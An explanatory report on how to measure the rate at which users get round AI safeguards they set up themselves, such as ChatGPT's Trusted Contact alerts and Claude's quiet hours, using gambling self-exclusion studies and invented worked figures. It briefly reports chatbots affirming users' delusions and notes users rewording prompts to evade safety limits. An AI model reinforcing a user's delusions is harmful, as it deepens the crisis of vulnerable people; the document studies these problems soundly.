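# Measuring how often users circumvent AI safeguards they set up themselves

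## What self-configured safeguards are and what counts as circumventing one

A self-configured safeguard is a protection that a person chooses and switches on for their own future benefit. In an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, it can be an alert that the company sends to a friend if the person seems to be in danger, a limit on late-night use, or a written instruction about how the chatbot should respond if an illness returns. The term excludes protections that a company, a parent or a law imposes, even if they work the same way. People mostly set up self-configured safeguards while they are well. They then encounter them in a worse state, sometimes in the middle of a crisis, and some people circumvent them.

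A user circumvents a safeguard when they use AI, by any route, in a way they set up the safeguard to prevent, while still wanting the safeguard in place on reflection. The circumvention rate is the share of a stated group who do this over a stated period. Direct measurements of this rate for AI assistants are scarce, and part of the difficulty is that both "getting round it" and "the share of users" can be defined in several ways.

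### Trusted Contact

The most developed example is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in ChatGPT on 7 May 2026. Parents could already receive alerts about signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account was linked to theirs. The new feature lets adults choose someone to receive an alert about themselves (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

An adult user sets up the safeguard by opening the settings, naming one other adult and giving an email address. ChatGPT then sends that person an invitation that explains the role. The safeguard takes effect only if the person accepts within one week. If they decline or don't respond in time, the user has to choose someone else.

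Once the contact has accepted, automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If they flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then reads what the user wrote, and aims to do so in under an hour. The contact receives a message only if the reviewers also see a serious concern. The message is deliberately short. It tells the contact that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but includes none of the chat.

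According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user is notified of every referral to a human reviewer. The user therefore learns, at what may be the worst moment of the crisis, that somebody they know could soon hear about it. This is considerate and respects the user's autonomy, but it also means they know the safeguard is about to take effect just when they have a motive to circumvent it.

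The user can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* lists the steps, which end with a confirmation and a brief message telling the contact that they no longer have the role. Contacts can also leave by asking OpenAI's support staff, who may take up to a week to act on the request, according to the company's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

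Trusted Contact does not block anything, so the definition of circumvention has to be adapted. The user sets it up to avoid going through a suicidal crisis with a chatbot while nobody else knows. They circumvent it when they have that conversation in a way that keeps the alert from going out, although on reflection they would want to keep the contact. An alert can also fail to go out because the contact has resigned, the automated systems miss the conversation, or the reviewers read it and see no serious concern. These failures leave the user unprotected, and a study of how well the feature works would have to count them, but none of them is circumvention by the user.

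The number of people enrolled in Trusted Contact is not public. A spokesperson told NPR (2026) that OpenAI had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. NPR's reporter and editor had never seen a prompt to enrol. A colleague who created a new account for the test saw no mention of the feature, and when the journalists asked the chatbot about it, it first suggested that they might be thinking of another app. OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to a user who seems to be in distress. If so, some people enrol during a crisis. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who ran focus groups with people who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts, found that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. A study would benefit from recording whether users enrolled in advance or during a crisis, since someone who agreed to the feature at a bad moment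 may never have wanted it on reflection.

### Advance statements and instruction protocols

In community crisis care, people who have repeated mental health crises sometimes write an advance directive, a document saying how they want others to treat them in the next one. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) proposed something similar for chatbots. They were concerned about psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, and reviewed about fifteen reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to feed delusional beliefs. The proposal first circulated as a 2025 preprint. The group's full article, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, appeared in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, and an abstract was published under the older title that July.

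The preprint's "digital advance statement" would build a patient's relapse-prevention plan into the AI system's behaviour. Its "personalised instruction protocol" is more concrete. As Sapatkin (2025) describes it in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, the patient writes a standing set of instructions, ideally with a clinician, and the chatbot then follows them. The instructions might list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of a relapse in thinking, mood and behaviour, and would permit the chatbot to step in gently if those patterns return. The patient could also write a message to themselves for the chatbot to show when they seem to be relapsing.

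Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, go further and propose that chatbots invite every user who seeks mental health support to fill in something of this kind. Some people in the reported cases had no history of psychosis, they note, so a scheme for diagnosed patients would miss them. They also acknowledge that a questionnaire about one's crises may drive away the many people who turn to a chatbot in distress because it asks nothing of them first.

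These remain proposals. The preprint of *Delusions by design?* called for urgent trials and for designing the tools with patients. There is no evidence yet for estimating how often people would circumvent an instruction protocol. One weakness is that if the protection is text the patient wrote, the patient can rewrite it unless someone else controls access to it, and may do so while in the state of mind it describes.

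### Limits on time

The simplest self-configured safeguards are limits on use. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes two that Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched in beta in July 2026. Users can ask for a reminder after a chosen amount of time in a day, or set "quiet hours" when they would rather do something else. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* says that users can override both. They can snooze or dismiss the reminder, and if they open Claude during quiet hours, they see a note about their earlier choice and a button to continue.

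Whether pressing "continue" counts as circumvention depends on what the user wanted from the setting. Someone who wanted a nudge, noticed it and decided to finish a piece of work has used the setting as intended. Someone who set quiet hours because they kept talking to Claude until four in the morning, and who presses "continue" every night and regrets it every day, has circumvented their own safeguard. The two presses look identical in a log, so a count of presses gives an upper limit on circumvention by this route but does little to show how far below that limit the true figure is.

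YouTube offers adults a similar reminder, which pauses the video until the viewer dismisses it. According to YouTube's *Take a break reminder*, the setting is off by default for adults and on by default for users aged 13 to 17. A circumvention rate should therefore include adults who turned the reminder on, since they configured it themselves, but not teenagers who never changed the setting, for whom it is a company default.

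### Ways round, and what each leaves behind

People can circumvent these safeguards in a few ways. The most important difference for measurement is whether the method leaves a record with the company that runs the safeguard.

Switching the setting off leaves the clearest record. OpenAI has to register the removal of a trusted contact in order to notify that person, so both the company and the contact have evidence of it. But OpenAI also instructs users to correct a contact's details by removing the contact and adding them again, after which the contact has another week to accept. A count of removals would therefore include users who were only updating a phone number along with those who wanted to escape the safeguard. Checking whether the user restored the contact, and how soon, would help to separate them.

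Users who reword stay in the same account and phrase things so that the automated systems do not flag them. The company has a record of the conversation, but with no flag, it would have to search for it. Even then, a reviewer could not easily tell whether the user was hiding something or simply talks that way, since people in distress are often indirect. Two interview studies that Pendse and colleagues discuss show that some users do reword on purpose. Some participants felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety limits cut them off, and responded by writing prompts to get past the limits. The company had set those limits, so this was not circumvention as defined here, but it does show that people who want to talk about a sensitive subject will sometimes change their wording to do so.

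A user can avoid a safeguard by switching to a new or borrowed account. OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile* explains that each account keeps its own chats, memory and settings. The company still receives the conversation, but under a different name or the lender's, and the only change on the enrolled account is that activity stops.

When a user moves to another company's app, the original provider sees only inactivity, just as it does on the old account when a user switches accounts, unless its automated systems flagged a conversation before the user left. People also become inactive because they are asleep, on holiday or getting better. Switching accounts and switching apps are both forms of displacement, which means taking a blocked activity somewhere else.

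### When it is not circumvention

Ana, an invented user, named her sister as her trusted contact in ChatGPT in the spring. One night in October she wanted to talk about suicidal thoughts but remembered that OpenAI might alert her sister, so she had the whole conversation in another app without opening ChatGPT. A week later she felt steadier, and when a friend asked whether she wanted to remove her sister as the contact, she said no. Ana circumvented her safeguard when she used the other app to avoid the alert.

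Ben named his partner as his crisis contact. After they separated, he spent two weeks thinking about who he would want to hear from in a crisis, talked it over with his therapist, and removed the contact without choosing another. This does not count as circumvention because Ben made a considered decision to drop the safeguard.

Chloe has a trusted contact in ChatGPT. At work, she uses a different assistant for spreadsheets because her employer pays for it, and she does so regardless of how she feels. This does not circumvent her safeguard, because she has not moved any conversations from ChatGPT to the other assistant.

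OpenAI's records would show a removal for Ben and only a night without chats for Ana. A researcher who could see both phones would find that each of them used a second app during a bad week. The cases differ in what each person was trying to do and what they wanted on reflection, neither of which appears in any log.

Circumvention is hard to distinguish from a change of mind, because people in crisis also make decisions and give reasons for them. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. A user who removes a contact "so as not to bother her" may therefore be describing a symptom. But removing a contact who has become frightening can be an excellent decision, even if a user in crisis makes it in ten minutes, so neither speed nor distress is enough to identify circumvention.

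A case report from London shows how hard it can be to classify a restriction. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose conversations with ChatGPT affirmed his grandiose beliefs during a manic episode after heavy drug use. While he was in hospital under a legal order, staff judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use and put him on a care plan that included the words "no ChatGPT". Because staff imposed that restriction, getting round it would not have counted towards the rate. After he went home, the restriction stayed in place with his consent, at his partner's urging. From then on it came close to a self-configured safeguard, though the decision was not his alone. During a later voluntary admission, which began with raised mood and poor insight, he refused his antipsychotic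 medication and the clinicians found that he had the capacity to do so, which shows that a person can be unwell and still make a decision that others must treat as his own.

The man also said he had put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. He did not say when. If he did it while the agreed restriction was in force, a device log would show him taking delusional material to a second chatbot, which would look like a clear case of displacement. He described it after he had recovered, while working out what had happened to him.

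Researchers have to decide what counts as circumvention before they look at the data. The most defensible rule is probably to ask people, once the crisis has passed, whether they still wanted the safeguard when they got round it, and to report unclear cases separately.

### Three rates from the same events

Suppose researchers have settled these questions and have complete data. The numbers here are invented. Over one year, 1,000 people have a safeguard in place. Of these, 200 have at least one crisis, for a total of 300 crisis episodes. Sixty people circumvent the safeguard, some more than once, in 75 episodes altogether.

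| Group counted (invented numbers) | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled users | 60 of 1,000 | 6% | Of everyone who sets this up, how many will get round it at least once in a year? |
| Users who had a crisis | 60 of 200 | 30% | If an enrolled person has a crisis this year, how likely are they to get round it at least once? |
| Crisis episodes | 75 of 300 | 25% | In any given crisis, how likely is it that the person gets round it? |

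All three are arithmetically correct, so a company that wanted a small number could publish 6% and a critic could reply with 30%.

The rate among enrolled users is the least informative about the safeguard itself, because it is the share of users who have a crisis (20%) multiplied by the share of those who then circumvent the safeguard (30%). In a second hypothetical service, whose users are more often unwell, 400 in 1,000 have a crisis. If 30% of them also circumvent the safeguard, the rate among enrolled users doubles to 12%, even though the safeguard is no worse. This matters when comparing a feature open to all adults, like Trusted Contact, with an instruction protocol that a clinic offers only to people who have already had psychosis.

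A clinician helping one patient to plan will want the 30%. Someone judging how often the protection is in force when it is needed will want the 25%, but that figure gives more weight to people with many crises, since a person with five episodes is counted five times. Extending the study for a second year tends to raise both person-based rates, because people have more chances to circumvent a safeguard at least once, while the rate per episode can stay the same.

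The groups themselves need clear definitions. For Trusted Contact, "enrolled" should mean that the contact accepted, since people whose invitation lapsed had nothing to circumvent. "Crisis" could mean a conversation that OpenAI's systems flagged or a period that the user later describes as one, and these two definitions will not cover the same people. A time limit has no crises to count, so the natural unit is each occasion on which the limit took effect.

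### The closest measured cases

Researchers have counted this sort of behaviour for much longer in gambling. In self-exclusion schemes, gamblers ask operators to bar them for a set time. A breach is gambling during that time, either at an operator that has barred them or, in some studies, anywhere. A gambler who finds another site is doing what Ana did with another app. But a gambling operator is supposed to turn the person away for the whole term, whereas a ChatGPT user can drop a trusted contact at any time. Counts of breaches also include some changes of mind, because researchers do not usually check whether the gambler still wanted the bar. The other source of numbers is studies of limits that people set on their own phone use, in which researchers can vary how strict the limit is and record what people then do. Those studies mostly concern everyday overuse by people who are well, rather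 than people in a suicidal crisis or a psychotic relapse. Figures from either field apply to AI assistants only by analogy.

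## Company records and why new accounts and other apps do not show up in them

The company that runs a safeguard can measure some circumvention from its own records. It has data on every enrolled user, including those who would never answer a survey, and it logs events as they happen, so the data don't depend on users' memories. But the records are tied to accounts, so they don't show when someone gets around the safeguard by opening a new account or using another app.

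### What one company can count

For Trusted Contact, OpenAI can record whether the contact accepted or declined the invitation, whether it expired, and whether someone later withdrew the invitation or removed the contact. The company also has the conversations that its automated systems flagged and, like any online service, can log when each account was active. From these records it could count how many enrolled accounts lost their contact in a given month, how many of those removals came within an hour of a flag, and how many accounts stopped being active soon after a flag.

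These counts also miss some conversations on OpenAI's own service, because the safeguard belongs to an account and not every type of ChatGPT account can have it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that in September the feature did not yet cover every way of using the chatbot. OpenAI promises to keep information about contacts only for as long as it needs to run the feature, with exceptions for legal, security and abuse-prevention reasons. Anyone who decides in 2028 to study the removals of 2026 may therefore find that the data no longer exist, so the company would have to plan the count in advance.

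As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have published how many adults have switched on a self-configured safeguard in an AI assistant, how many later removed it, or how often they override it. The closest is OpenAI's remark about "good adoption." OpenAI has published an estimate on a sensitive subject before. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (2025) calculated to be about 1.2 million people. It could presumably also publish the number of accounts with an accepted contact and the number that removed the contact within a day of a flag. Neither number would be a circumvention rate, but both would give researchers a starting point.

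### Breaches that nobody detects

A flag on an enrolled account usually means that the safeguard is working, so a count of flags includes people who tried to get around it by rewording their messages and failed, but misses those who succeeded.

A small gambling study gives an idea of how big such a gap can be. In Tasmania, gamblers can bar themselves from particular venues, and at the time of the study staff had to recognise them from photographs. For *Investigating the use and effectiveness of the Tasmanian Gambling (Self) Exclusion Program*, Ly (2010) interviewed 29 people who were barred or had been in the past. Seventeen had breached the bar at least once by going back to a venue they had barred themselves from. Adding up Ly's figures for each person gives 371 breaches, of which staff detected 29, or about 8%.

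Venue records are much more accurate for counting people than for counting breaches. Of the 17 interviewees who breached, staff caught 12 at least once, because someone who keeps going back has many chances to be recognised. If the venues had pooled their records, they would have moderately underestimated the share of the 29 interviewees who had breached, at 41% (12) instead of 59% (17). Their count of breaches would have been too low by a factor of about 13. For a safeguard like Trusted Contact, undercounting breaches is more worrying, because detecting a user's sixth crisis conversation is little help if the first five were just as dangerous.

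These figures are rough because people were recalling events from up to eight years earlier, and one participant's estimate of 125 breaches, none detected, makes up a third of the total. Without that person, the share detected rises to about 12%. Not every breach was an attempt to gamble. Five of the 17 said they first went back at least partly to test the system, and one of those five did not play at all. Under the definition used here, going back only to test whether staff are paying attention does not count as circumvention.

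The interviewees mostly blamed the missed breaches on staff who did not know the photographs or did not care. Two of them described visiting five quiet hotels in one day after barring themselves from all five. They stayed at least an hour in each, and nobody stopped them. Ly recommended electronic identification. An AI company already has something similar, because logging in identifies the user's account. Its difficulty is recognising what a conversation is about, which has no equivalent in the Tasmanian scheme, so the 8% should not be applied to AI companies.

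The arithmetic does carry over. The total number of breaches is the number detected divided by the share that the company detects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company detects 30 successful circumventions within its enrolled accounts. If it detects half of them, there were 60. If it detects 8%, there were 375. The company cannot learn that share from the same records, because they omit the cases it failed to detect. Ly could estimate that share only by asking the gamblers.

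### Accounts that fall silent

Just over half of Ly's interviewees had also gambled at venues they had not barred themselves from. Staff at the barred venues could not have known this, however good they were at recognizing faces, because they could see only that a customer had stopped coming.

An AI company is in the same position. For example, four enrolled ChatGPT users might all stop using their accounts on 3 March without removing their trusted contacts. Dev has recovered from a bad winter and no longer wants to talk to a chatbot at night. Ella is bored with ChatGPT. Farid has opened a second account so that he can talk about suicide without triggering an alert, and Grace has moved to a rival's app for the same reason. OpenAI would have the same entry for all four (last active on 3 March, contact still in place), even though only Farid and Grace circumvented the safeguard.

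Timing can provide weak evidence of circumvention. An account that stops being used minutes after ChatGPT warns the user of a possible alert looks more suspicious than one whose use declines over six weeks. Yet a user who follows the warning's advice to talk to the contact directly may well close the app to call them, so a sudden stop can mean either that the safeguard worked or that the user evaded it.

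Gambling operators have this problem even though they record every bet in detail. Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, examined 7,732 British customers who barred themselves for six months from Unibet, an online operator whose parent company employed Catania. About 19% had no days of gambling on the account beforehand, and half barred themselves within the first week. On average, they had also spent far less than 141 customers who had closed their accounts after telling Unibet that they were addicted. Catania and Griffiths suggest that many self-excluders were annoyed with the operator or wanted its promotional emails to stop, though they acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from their own data. They cite an earlier study in which 26% of online self-excluders gave annoyance as their reason. An account with no bets might belong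 to someone who hardly gambles, or equally to someone with a serious problem who was going from site to site and barring themselves from each.

This affects both the numerator and the denominator of a circumvention rate. Some of the people enrolled in a safeguard will never have needed it, and others will have turned it on out of curiosity. When these people stop using the app, their accounts become inactive too.

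Comparing enrolled users with similar people who never enrolled helps with part of the problem. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* (Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues, 2019) compared all 4,887 customers who barred themselves for the first time from the French poker site Winamax over about six years with 4,451 customers of the same sex, age and length of membership who had never done so. The self-excluders lost an average of €399 in the four weeks before the bar, and were losing €32 a year after it ended. This drop does not by itself show that self-exclusion worked.

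But the heaviest players in the comparison group also cut down, without barring themselves. Among customers who had lost more than €170 in four weeks, later losses did not clearly differ between those who had barred themselves and those who had not. The comparison group included only 79 such customers, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Still, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Luquiens and colleagues think many heavy gamblers recover on their own. Another likely reason is that people selected for an unusually bad month tend to have a better one later.

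The decline could also include people who had switched to another poker site. Luquiens and colleagues had no data from other operators and acknowledge that players could have switched during the bar. They measured what happened after the bar ended, partly because players could not use Winamax while it lasted. They report no missing data, but this applies only to Winamax's files, which could not include play on other sites, the play that matters most for measuring circumvention. Opening a new account under a false name was at least harder, because French gamblers have to provide an identity card to open an account, which should prevent it. If an AI company lets people sign up with only an email address, Farid's route of opening a new account is as open as Grace's.

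Researchers also have to choose how long an account must be inactive before they count it as silent. Ana, the invented user from the previous section who spent one October night on another app, was probably back on ChatGPT within days. If the cutoff is 30 days, they will count her as an active user and see no sign that she used another app.

### Upper and lower limits on the rate

A company cannot tell which inactive users circumvented their safeguard, but it can calculate the lowest and highest rates that its records allow. In a hypothetical example, a company follows 1,000 enrolled accounts for a year, each belonging to a different person. The records show circumvention in 100 accounts, and those users later confirm that they still wanted the safeguard. Another 400 accounts become inactive, and the remaining 500 stay active and show nothing unusual.

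| Share of the 400 silent users who moved to get round the safeguard (invented numbers) | People who circumvented it | Rate among enrolled users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| A quarter | 100 + 100 = 200 | 20% |
| Half | 100 + 200 = 300 | 30% |
| All | 100 + 400 = 500 | 50% |

The rate is at least 10%. It would be 50% if every silent user had moved to another account or app to escape the safeguard, which is hard to believe, but the company's records can't rule it out.

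Even 50% is not a true ceiling, because some of the 500 active users may have a second account or another app for their worst nights. If *m* is the share of silent users who circumvented the safeguard and *h* is the share of active users who did so out of sight, then:

rate = (100 + 400*m* + 500*h*) / 1,000

If one in ten active users did this, every rate in the table would rise by five percentage points. If all the active and silent users did, the rate would be 100%. The records therefore establish only a lower limit, and anyone who quotes an upper limit of 50% is assuming that *h* is zero.

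The lower limit also depends on an assumption, which holds here because the 100 users confirmed what had happened. If the company had only counted removals made during a crisis, some would have been considered changes of mind. If there were 30 of those, the limit would fall to 7%.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow the range. With a million accounts in the same proportions, the limits would still be 10% and 50%. A larger sample reduces error from chance, but the error here comes from not knowing what happened to the silent users. A company that reported "10%, based on one million accounts" would be giving a precise figure for only the circumvention it can see.

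Finding out about even a few of the silent users would narrow the range. Suppose the company picks 80 of the 400 at random and writes to them. Sixty reply, and 15 of these say that they moved to get round the safeguard. If none of the 20 who did not reply did so, the share is 15 out of 80 and the overall rate is 17.5%. If all 20 did, the share is 35 out of 80 and the overall rate is 27.5%. The range is now 10 points wide instead of 40. These limits ignore sampling error, which matters in a sample of 80, and they still assume that *h* is zero. They also depend on people being honest with the company whose safeguard they got round.

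### How many people already use more than one chatbot

Without such a follow-up, a reasonable guess at *m* and *h* depends partly on how readily people turn to a second chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots. ChatGPT is used by 44% of adults, Gemini by 24%, Copilot by 17%, Meta AI by 14%, Grok by 8%, Claude by 6% and Character.ai by 3%. These shares add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user must use about 2.4 of the seven.

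That average does not show how many people use more than one chatbot. Given these shares, it could be anywhere from about 39% of chatbot users to all of them. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the same seven shares add up to 148% among adults under 30 and 55% among those aged 65 and over, though part of that gap arises because fewer older people use chatbots at all. The question was also about which chatbots people "ever" use, so someone who tried Copilot once at work and someone who talks to it every night would both say yes.

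Apptopia, which estimates how people use mobile apps, reported in *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) that 86% of US users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. It counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times within a month. Earlier in the year, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) put the share using at least two apps at about 20%, which Fortune (2026) reported as one in five. That seems to be the figure Apptopia later described as counting any app a person opened even once. The two briefs cover different months, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference between 20% in the earlier brief and 14% in the later one.

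A threshold of five suits a business that wants to know which products people have adopted, but it misses people who circumvent a safeguard only a few times a month. Ana opened the other app on one night, so Apptopia would count her among the 86% who use a single chatbot. It would do the same if she had opened the app on four nights that month. Counting a single opening would include her, but it would also include everyone who tried a new chatbot out of curiosity. No threshold can separate Ana from those users, because the difference is her reason for opening the app.

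Both counts miss Farid, whose second account is in the same app as his first. They would probably also miss anyone who used a rival AI service through a web browser.

Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in their old app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a new one. It studied four groups: people who added Claude to ChatGPT, people who did the reverse, and Grok users who added one or the other. Time in the old app fell by 13.5% in the first group and rose in the other three.

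If that is typical, people who take up a rival app often use their original account as much as before, and the 500 active users in the worked example deserve as much suspicion as the 400 silent ones. But the measure is the average time per person active on a given day, so anyone who abandons the old app drops out of it, and the average could rise simply because the less committed users had left.

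These figures are not estimates of *m* or *h*. Most people with two chatbots presumably use the second for work, like Chloe in the previous section. Only 10% of the adults in Pew Research Center's survey use chatbots for emotional support or advice. People who have only one app today can also move easily, since downloading another takes a minute. Still, the figures make it hard to defend an analysis that sets *h* to zero without comment.

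### Linking accounts

A company can look for people like Farid by linking accounts that seem to belong to the same person, perhaps because they share an email address, phone number, payment card or device. This can wrongly link different people, such as a couple who share a card or a family who share a tablet. It can also miss links when one person's accounts have different details. The company can't match on payment details for people who have never paid. A borrowed account is especially hard to link to the borrower because all its details belong to someone else.

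False links raise the estimated rate and missed links lower it, so the errors can cancel out and make a poor method look accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of the 400 silent users opened a second account with the same company. The matching finds 42 of them but also links 17 of the other 340 users to accounts that are not theirs. The company reports 59 second accounts, which is close to the true 60, but 17 of those links (29%) are to the wrong person. Requiring two details to match would remove many of the false links but would also miss more of the real ones.

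Errors in linking accounts may be tolerable in a statistic if they cancel out, but they would matter far more if the company used the links to extend the safeguard. For example, the company might wrongly link Farid's account to his flatmate's and apply Farid's alert to both. If the flatmate then wrote about suicide in what he believed was a private conversation, Farid's mother would get a message saying that her son may be in danger.

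Linking a user's accounts intrudes on their privacy even when the links are correct. People keep separate accounts for many reasons, so a second account is not evidence of circumvention. To find out whether someone used it to avoid an alert, the company would have to examine their conversations on that account, where they never agreed to the safeguard. Some people open a second account specifically to keep a subject separate from their name. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and a company known to link its customers' accounts to study their crises would be unlikely to reassure them. Some might move to a rival's app, where the company could not observe them, and its measured rate of circumvention could then fall while the true rate rose.

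A company could limit the damage by linking only a random sample of accounts, having software rather than staff classify the conversations, and deleting the links once it has a count. That would give a rough estimate of how many people use a second account with the same company to get round a safeguard. The estimate would still not include Grace, who went to another company.

Better matching of accounts within OpenAI's records cannot show what Grace does on a rival's app. Winamax had its customers' identity documents, which are about as reliable a link as a company could get, but it still could not see what they did on other poker sites. To find Grace, OpenAI would need a rival's customer list, or the rival would need OpenAI's list of people with a trusted contact. The companies could compare scrambled versions of email addresses through a third party, so that neither saw the other's full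 list. But the comparison would still single out people who had arranged for someone to be alerted if they talked about suicide, and Grace never agreed to let one company share that information with another. A study could avoid that objection by getting her consent before following her across providers.

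## Surveys of people who barred themselves from gambling

Researchers have asked self-excluded gamblers whether they gambled anyway, and the share who said yes ranged from 8% in a British survey to 68% at a Swedish clinic. Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as a breach, though some schemes probably also work better than others.

### What the surveys found

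Since 2019, adults in Sweden have been able to bar themselves from all licensed gambling companies at once, for a month or longer, through a state register called Spelpaus. Licensed sites check every log-in against the register, and the bar also covers the state-owned casinos.

*Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed 997 members of a market research panel who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five of them had used Spelpaus, and 25 of those (38%) said they had gambled while barred. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) later put similar questions to 1,505 panel members who had gambled at least once in the past year. Of these, 135 had barred themselves; 133 of them answered the question about gambling while barred, and 65 (49%) said they had.

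The highest Swedish figure comes from Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), who studied 85 people seeking help at a treatment clinic. Of those who had barred themselves, 68% had gone on gambling at unlicensed sites.

Britain's scheme, GAMSTOP, lets people bar themselves from all licensed online gambling for six months, one year or five years. In 2024 the research company Ipsos evaluated it for the non-profit group that runs it. According to GAMSTOP's annual review, Ipsos sent a survey to 175,000 users, and 8% of the 4,651 who replied said they had used unlicensed or illegal operators.

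Pondugala and Emdad surveyed 832 adults in the United States who had barred themselves from gambling at least once, and reported a breach rate of 26.7% (*Harms rise as online betting and sports gaming expand rapidly*).

| Survey | People who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish panel, 2020 | 65 self-excluders among frequent online gamblers | Any gambling during the bar | 38% |
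| Swedish panel, 2022 | 133 self-excluders among past-year gamblers | Any gambling during the bar | 49% |
| Swedish clinic | Self-excluders among 85 people seeking treatment | Gambling at unlicensed sites during the bar | 68% |
| GAMSTOP, 2024 | 4,651 GAMSTOP users | Use of unlicensed or illegal operators | 8% |
| United States | 832 adults who had barred themselves at least once | "Breach", which the abstract does not define | 26.7% |

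Older research mostly concerns casinos and other physical venues, and its results vary even more. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review by Kotter and colleagues in which, depending on the study, 8% to 55% of people who barred themselves from casinos had gambled there anyway, and 12% to 75% had gambled somewhere else. Among people who barred themselves from other venues, 9% to 59% had gambled there anyway, and 23% to 59% had gambled somewhere else.

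### What counts as a breach

The Swedish surveys counted all gambling, including kinds that Spelpaus does not cover, such as lottery tickets bought in a shop. In 2020, nine of the 25 people who had gambled while barred had bought such tickets. Respondents could name several kinds of gambling, so the published figures do not show how many had only bought tickets. But 13 had played at online casinos, which Spelpaus is meant to prevent. The share of the 65 who gambled on something Spelpaus covers was therefore between 20% and 38%. The same reasoning gives 30% to 49% for 2022, when 40 people named online casinos.

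The British figure of 8% is based on a much narrower count. SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) reports from the same evaluation that 75% of users had stopped gambling online and "almost half" had stopped altogether. So about a quarter were still gambling online, and just over half in some form. Much of that gambling may be consistent with GAMSTOP, which does not cover betting shops or scratch cards. If Ipsos had counted as broadly as the Swedish researchers did, its figure would have been nearer to 50% than to 8%.

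That leaves a gap between the quarter who still gambled online and the 8% who reported using unlicensed operators. Some people's bars may have ended, and others may have found a way onto licensed sites or used unlicensed ones without knowing it. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) surveyed 2,046 people who had recently gambled online. When respondents were asked to name the unlicensed sites they had used, only 38% could name one, and many named licensed companies. Among those who said they had never knowingly used an unlicensed site, 22% had at some time done something that suggested they had used one, though some of these signs are weak.

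People also want different things from a bar. In the Ipsos survey, 55% of users said they joined to stop gambling online altogether and 51% to spend less (Gamstop, 2024), so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. Someone who wanted to spend less and now makes a small bet once a month at an unlicensed site has breached the bar, but may feel that it worked.

Expanding a scheme to cover more sites can raise the measured breach rate even when fewer people gamble. In an invented example, 100 people bar themselves from one gambling site. Five get back in and another 40 gamble at rival sites. If researchers count only gambling at barred sites, the breach rate is 5%. The scheme then expands to cover all licensed sites. Now 15 people get into a barred site and another 10 use unlicensed ones. The breach rate has tripled to 15%, although the number of people gambling has fallen from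 45 to 25.

Pondugala and Emdad found that people in centralised government schemes were less likely to breach their self-exclusion than people who used a single operator's tool or a third party's. This may be because broad schemes work better, but people chose their own scheme, and those willing to bar themselves from everything at once may have been more determined to stop.

### "Ever" and "now"

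The reported breach rate rose from 38% to 49% between the two Swedish panel surveys. Both surveys asked about any bar since the Spelpaus register opened, which was 17 months before the first survey and 41 months before the second. People in the second survey had therefore had longer to bar themselves, sometimes repeatedly, and to breach, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Spelpaus became easier to get around.

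The rise could also be chance. If the self-excluders were random samples, the margin of error would run from about 28% to 51% for the first survey and from 41% to 57% for the second. Part of the difference also comes from how the percentages were calculated. The total behind the 38% includes two people who declined to answer, while the total behind the 49% excludes such people. Excluding them from the first survey too raises its figure to 40%.

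The results of the Gambling Commission's survey depend heavily on the period covered. Nine per cent of respondents had knowingly used an unlicensed site at some time, but only 2% had done so in the past four weeks. A figure like the 2% is needed to estimate how many people a safeguard is currently failing. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to recommend the safeguard to a friend for the next year, because the 2% covers only four weeks and the 9% covers a different length of time for each person.

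Gamstop's annual review doesn't state the period its 8% covers. Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* reports Ipsos's conclusion as being about use of unlicensed operators since people registered. If the 8% measures this, it combines people who joined in 2018 with people who had been barred for only a few months.

### Who was asked

The Swedish panel surveys included only people who had gambled in the past year. They therefore left out the people for whom the bar worked best, those who had barred themselves and then not gambled for a year. Håkansson and Widinghoff acknowledge that someone who had been barred for the previous year was less likely to be in their sample.

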